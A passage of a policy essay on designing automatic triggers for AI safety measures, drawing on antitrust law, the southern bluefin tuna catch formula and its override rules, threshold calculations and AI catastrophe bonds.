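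This objection is weaker against the waiting period than against compulsory testing and audits, which cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. A start-up that doesn't train frontier models wouldn't have to wait. The leading companies would lose most, because their best models would be kept out of research for two or three months while others caught up. Le Pogam's worry about officials does apply to the waiting period, because the agency could lengthen it "substantially", and a company with influence there might get a shorter one.

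### What antitrust law allows

Rival developers that agree on a waiting period without a new law risk breaking antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay products or limit their quality restricts competition, and a safety motive may not excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unreasonable.

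Courts usually treat common technical standards more leniently, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Developers therefore take less legal risk in agreeing on how to test a model than in agreeing on when to release one. Even a public offer to slow down if others do could be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with analysts to invite its only rival to end a price war. An offer to pause for safety has a much better purpose, but it also publicly invites rivals to hold back.

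Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said the same month that companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before giving the public more assurance, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The two statements are compatible, because Altman meant measures a company can adopt alone, such as independent auditors and written safety cases before large training runs, while Amodei's September plan included common limits on the rate of progress, which rivals would have to agree on.

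A law would remove most of the difficulty, because companies that obey the same statute aren't making an agreement with each other, and they are free to lobby for it together. Congress could also exempt a narrow safety agreement from the Sherman Act. But a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to a few congressional offices by early autumn contained no waiting period. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, as explaining that some ideas in Amodei's first pacing essay were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn them into policy language.

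## How can a trigger be designed to leave room for judgement?

A rule for AI can combine a trigger with human judgement, whether a company or Congress writes it. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), an international body that manages a badly depleted fish, has combined the two since 2011. It uses a formula to set the total catch and has written down when its scientists may advise departing from the formula.

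### A catch limit set by formula

The commission's decision-making had broken down. According to CCSBT's specification of the formula, there were conflicting views on how to assess the stock and no agreed way to turn scientific advice into a limit. Agreeing on a formula took nine years. Work began in 2002, after years of traditional management had failed to reverse the stock's decline (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2016).

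The current version, the Cape Town Procedure, dates from 2019. It uses three indices: the number of two-year-old fish, the catch rate of Japanese longline boats, and the trend in breeding adults, which scientists estimate from how many close relatives turn up in genetic samples. In simplified form,

new limit = old limit × (1 + c + a) × j

where c depends on the catch rate, a on the adults and j on the young fish.

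To estimate the number of young fish, scientists take a tissue sample from each of T fish and release them. A year later they test S fish from the catch and find that R of them were in the first group. The estimate is T × S / R, which for 2016 was 2,952 × 15,389 / 20, or about 2.27 million. The formula uses N, the average of up to five years of these estimates. If N is between 1 million and 2.6 million, j is 1 and the young fish don't affect the limit. Below that band, j is (N / 1 million)^1.5, and above it, j is (N / 2.6 million)^0.25. An average 20% below the band therefore cuts the limit by 28%, while one 20% above the band raises it by less than 5%.

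No single decision can change the limit by more than 3,000 tonnes. This helps fleets to plan, but it weakens the response to a collapse. For example, a 28% cut from the 2026 limit of 20,647 tonnes would be nearly twice the maximum change.

### Testing the formula on simulated fish

Testing the candidate formulas on real tuna would have taken decades and might have wiped out the stock, so the scientists used simulated fish. They built a set of computer models of the population, each with different assumptions about uncertain factors such as the stock's productivity. For each model, they generated the survey data that population would produce, including measurement errors. They fed the data into a candidate formula, removed the resulting catch from the simulated population and repeated the process for the next period.

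*A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks* (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2015) describes scenarios ranging from pessimistic to optimistic. The aim was to find a formula that worked acceptably in all of them, even if another formula did better in the most likely one. Once the commission has chosen a formula, nobody changes it between reviews.

These tests cover only the surprises that the modellers thought of. A meeting report by ICCAT (2026), the commission for Atlantic tunas, records a discussion of how to measure the remaining room for error. Its scientists would increase the climate disturbance in a simulation until the formula stopped performing well.

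### When scientists may depart from the formula

CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* sets out what happens in "exceptional circumstances". Every year the scientific committee checks whether something has affected the formula's inputs, whether the fish or the fishery have changed in ways the simulations didn't cover, and whether boats have caught more than the limit. One possible sign of exceptional circumstances is an index outside the range that 95% of the simulations produced.

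The committee first decides whether the circumstances are exceptional, then whether they are severe enough to change the limit. It can act only on evidence presented at its own meeting, and the rules forbid "tinkering" with small adjustments. If the danger is overfishing, the committee can recommend a limit lower than the formula's but not a higher one. The commission makes the final decision.

ICCAT (2023) has a more explicit presumptive trigger for bluefin tuna. Its commission "shall" adopt the formula's limits unless its scientists identify exceptional circumstances.

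The southern committee has declared exceptional circumstances several times, but none of the cases CCSBT describes led to a different limit. The most worrying was in 2025, when budget cuts disrupted the programme for counting young fish. CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025) records that the scientists called this exceptional and urged the commission to restore the programme. They still recommended the largest increase the formula allows, to 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029. An unusually high catch rate in 2026 was also considered exceptional, but it didn't change the limit either.

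The fish population is recovering. Its reproductive capacity fell to 10% of its original level in 2009, and CCSBT put it at 28% in 2026, with a range from 21% to 37%. It is hard to say how much of the recovery is due to the formula, because we can't see what would have happened under negotiated limits. The budget cut also exposes a weakness that a good override rule doesn't fix, since the governments that want to catch the fish also pay for the measurements that could lower their catch limits.

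### Any, all or a combined score

The tuna formula combines its indices into one score, so several mildly bad readings can add up to a cut. But a good reading can also hide a bad one, as when a misleadingly high catch rate offsets a real decline in adults.

Another option is to act when any index crosses its threshold. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes this for a hypothetical government project to build AI that matches people in every kind of thinking. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever training compute had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. This approach reduces missed events but increases false alarms. If three indices each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm per test, and staff test every two months, the chance of at least one false alarm in a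 year is 60%. That rate is acceptable if an alarm only leads to a report, but too high if it leads to a long pause.

Requiring every index to cross its threshold would nearly eliminate those false alarms, but a company could then avoid the trigger by keeping just one index low. According to the Frontier Model Forum, how to use different kinds of threshold together is still an open question for AI.

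### Who declares a crossing, and who can overrule it?

An independent calculation agent makes it less likely that a trigger will be interpreted in the company's favour, but the agent needs access, expertise and money, which often come from the company it is judging. In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) suggest that a neutral body could assign auditors to developers in rotation from an approved pool, and that auditors shouldn't sell advice to the developers they audit. The drawback of rotation is that each new auditor has to learn how the company's systems work.

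Letting a named body override the trigger, provided it publishes its reasons, protects against false alarms that the designers didn't foresee, but it also makes that body a target for lobbying. The fisheries rules limit this risk by having the question of whether something unusual has happened decided separately from the question of what to do about it. Each override could also expire after, say, 30 days, so that the body would have to defend it again with newer evidence.

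Stelling and colleagues found that AI developers' policies often leave it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Seven of the 12 companies they assessed scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero.

### Freedom to act early but not to ignore the trigger

A rule might let an official act before the threshold is reached but not cancel the trigger once it fires. The earlier break-even example shows why this can work. Suppose the official in that example, who detects danger better than the trigger does, acts on only half of his warnings. If his errors are independent of the trigger's, the expected losses are as follows.

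| Arrangement | Loss if a false alarm costs 5 | Loss if a false alarm costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 2.45 | 6.50 |
| Official alone | 5.36 | 6.38 |
| Official can act without the trigger but can't cancel it | 1.60 | 6.56 |
| Official can't act without the trigger and cancels it whenever he wouldn't have acted himself | 6.21 | 6.31 |

When false alarms do little harm, even an official who is reluctant to act improves on the trigger if he can only activate measures when it has not fired, but he does great damage if he can cancel it. When false alarms do a lot of harm, the four arrangements are about equally bad, and a better index would help more than changing the official's powers.

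The usual danger with this design is that people treat the threshold as permission. A manager who is worried about a model may be told that there is nothing to discuss because it hasn't crossed the threshold yet. Hastings-Woodhouse would let both technical staff and leaders call an emergency pause, and wants staff to have a protected way to raise concerns. One precedent for urgent warnings is CRITIC, an American intelligence channel set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

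### Starting automatically and ending by decision

A trigger can start a safety measure automatically and leave people to decide when to end it, as when a reactor shuts down automatically but is restarted only when people decide to do so. This avoids delay at the start, when hesitation does most harm, and allows for judgement later, when people know more. The weakness is that people may cut a measure back too soon, as confused operators did with the automatic emergency cooling at Three Mile Island. Whoever ends a measure therefore needs written conditions for doing so.

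Flood measures can be lifted once the river has fallen. A model's abilities don't decline in the same way, so waiting for the index to drop would make the measure permanent. The condition for lifting it has to concern the safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests formal checkpoints at which developers must make a positive case that it is safe to continue. The body judging that case would face commercial pressure to accept it, and the pressure would grow with every week of delay. A minimum duration would at least stop the company from arguing for a restart on the first day.

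### What happens when nobody can measure the index?

If a missing reading means no action, a company benefits when a test breaks, but if a missing reading fires the trigger, a technical fault can stop the company's work. The tuna formula gives a missing year of gene-tagging data no weight and relies on the other years in its five-year average. This is reasonable for one missing year, but if the data kept going missing, the catch limit would depend on older and older fish counts.

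For AI, where the index rises quickly, a better default would be to assume that it has kept growing. Suppose the threshold is 8 hours, the last reliable measurement was 5 hours and time horizons double every four months. Without a new measurement, the developer would have to treat the threshold as crossed after about 2.7 months. It could avoid this by producing a valid test, which gives it a reason to repair the measurement. However, the estimate would be too low if growth suddenly accelerated.

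Tests can also be too easy to show whether a model is dangerous. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For example, testers could see whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. As long as the model fails easier tests that it would need to pass first, the developer can skip the limit eval. Once the model passes the limit eval, there is no practical way to learn more, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model is dangerous and act accordingly. Some models that pass would not be dangerous, because succeeding in a controlled test is easier than causing harm outside it.

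### When to revise the threshold

CCSBT reviews its formula every six years, and never in a year when it calculates a new limit. Members therefore can't reopen the formula just because they dislike the limit it is about to produce. A bad formula can stay in force for years, although the committee can call for an earlier review in exceptional circumstances.

Freezing the formula is also not enough if people can still change how they compute the index. In 2020 the scientists found that one unusually high catch-rate figure came from the way their statistical methods filled in values for areas where boats no longer fished. They have been improving the methods since, and in 2025 they used a revised series to calculate the new limit. They had good reasons, but changing the method in the same year as a decision can have the same effect as moving the threshold.

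Six years between reviews would be far too long for AI. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 260,000-fold in that time. A developer could instead review its threshold every six months, and prohibit itself from raising the threshold once the index reached half that level. On that trend, the prohibition would apply for the last four months before the trigger fired. The developer could still lower the threshold at any time.

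### Placing an early-warning threshold

Suppose, using invented numbers, that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 32 hours, horizons double every four months, safeguards take six months to install and the developer tests its models every two months. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger threshold the day after a test. The developer finds out two months later and needs six more months to install the safeguards, so the threshold has to be reached eight months before models become dangerous. Horizons double twice in that time, so the threshold should be 32 / 4 = 8 hours.

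The test might also understate what the model can do. If the true horizon could be twice the measured one, the threshold has to be halved again, to 4 hours. In general,

threshold = D / (m × 2^(L / d))

where D is the dangerous level, m is the factor by which the test may understate ability, L is the warning time needed and d is the doubling time.

| Change to the example | Warning time needed | Threshold if the test is accurate | Threshold if it may show half the true value |
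|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 months | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Tests every month | 7 months | 9.5 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Safeguards take two months to install | 4 months | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| Horizons double every two months | 8 months | 2 hours | 1 hour |

Preparing safeguards in advance helps much more here than testing more often. It also reduces the heavy burden of caution. If the test turns out to be accurate, a 4-hour threshold is crossed about a year before the danger, and the safeguards are in place four to six months before anyone needs them. A company whose rivals have no such rule will find that hard to accept. The company could ease this burden by tying only the preparation of safeguards to the early threshold and restrictions on the model to a later one. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly recommends a significant gap between the abilities that staff must report and those that would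 stop the project.

Despite the long warning, the design leaves little margin for error. We can measure that margin with ICCAT's idea of increasing the disturbance, here the speed at which horizons double, until the rule fails. With an accurate test, a 4-hour threshold gives enough warning as long as horizons double no faster than every 2.7 months. If the test shows only half the true value, the safeguards are late if the doubling time falls below four months. Real designers would also need different thresholds, since the best models had already passed both 4 and 8 hours by early 2026.

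### Testing a trigger without past disasters

Designers can check a trigger by applying it to past events, as Hassan's team did with river records going back to 1987. They can also apply it to invented but plausible events. You's *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, an article for actuaries, recommends doing this to show a buyer where the payout and the loss would differ.

An AI developer could work out when a proposed trigger would have fired for each of its past models. Since none of those models caused a catastrophe, this would show roughly how often the trigger raises false alarms, but almost nothing about how often it would miss a real catastrophe. AI Frontiers, an online magazine, calls the lack of historical data the core challenge of insuring AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that NIST, the American standards agency,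 build a database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's system for reporting safety problems. More reports would help with common failures first.

Simulation worked for tuna, but it is a weaker substitute in AI. Biologists knew roughly how fish breed and die, and had long catch records to check their models against. Nobody has an equally well-tested model of how a new AI ability leads to a disaster.

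Drills can still test the parts of a trigger that don't depend on a disaster. An outside body could announce a practice threshold crossing and time how long the developer takes to restrict access. If safeguards expected to take six months took nine, the threshold in the example would have to drop from 4 hours to about 2.4. Testers could also hide a harmless ability in a model and see whether a second team finds it. Staff may try harder when they know they're being watched, so some drills should be unannounced.

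### Paying out on AI triggers

Insurers already sell cover with automatic triggers for small AI failures. The Bermuda insurer Mosaic and Munich Re offer up to €15 million for losses when an AI system misses a pre-agreed accuracy target, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses* and a later article in the same newspaper. Munich Re says this kind of insurance suits frequent errors that each do little damage. A related AIG product pays for cloud outages using a formula based on downtime and its likely financial effect (Carrier Management, 2026).

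For rarer and larger harms, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds that developers would sponsor. It discusses three possible triggers. Damages awarded by a court would be an accurate trigger but a slow one. A measurable event, such as "an AI autonomously gaining access to resources above a certain threshold", would be faster, but somebody would have to specify which events reliably indicate a catastrophe. Total losses from AI across the industry would avoid disputes over which company was to blame, but would make each company less accountable for its own failures.

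The article suggests that a specified technical failure should move the money into escrow, and that a court should release it after confirming that the developer is liable. This design also starts automatically and ends with a decision. It would ensure that the money was available, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

Daniel Reti and a colleague, who proposed the bonds, guess that a catastrophe bond would lose an average of 2% of its value a year and that investors would want an annual return of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could hold roughly $350 million to $500 million. That is at most half of the $1 billion in damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. Developers with better safety practices would pay less, so the bonds might also prevent some harm. There is no record of losses to base these figures on, and Reti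 runs a start-up that measures AI risk (AI Frontiers, *Daniel Reti*). GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also mentions catastrophe bonds, alongside a mutual insurer owned by developers and government support.

Papyshev and colleagues leave the wording of the trigger to each developer. They argue that the market would discourage vague or overly narrow triggers because investors would demand a higher return. This is doubtful for narrow triggers. Investors lose their money when the trigger fires, so they should accept a lower return on a bond that rarely pays out, as the paper's own model implies. The people harmed by an event the trigger misses aren't party to the sale. If lawmakers made such bonds compulsory, they would have to set a minimum standard for the trigger. Otherwise, developers could comply most cheaply by issuing bonds that almost never pay out.
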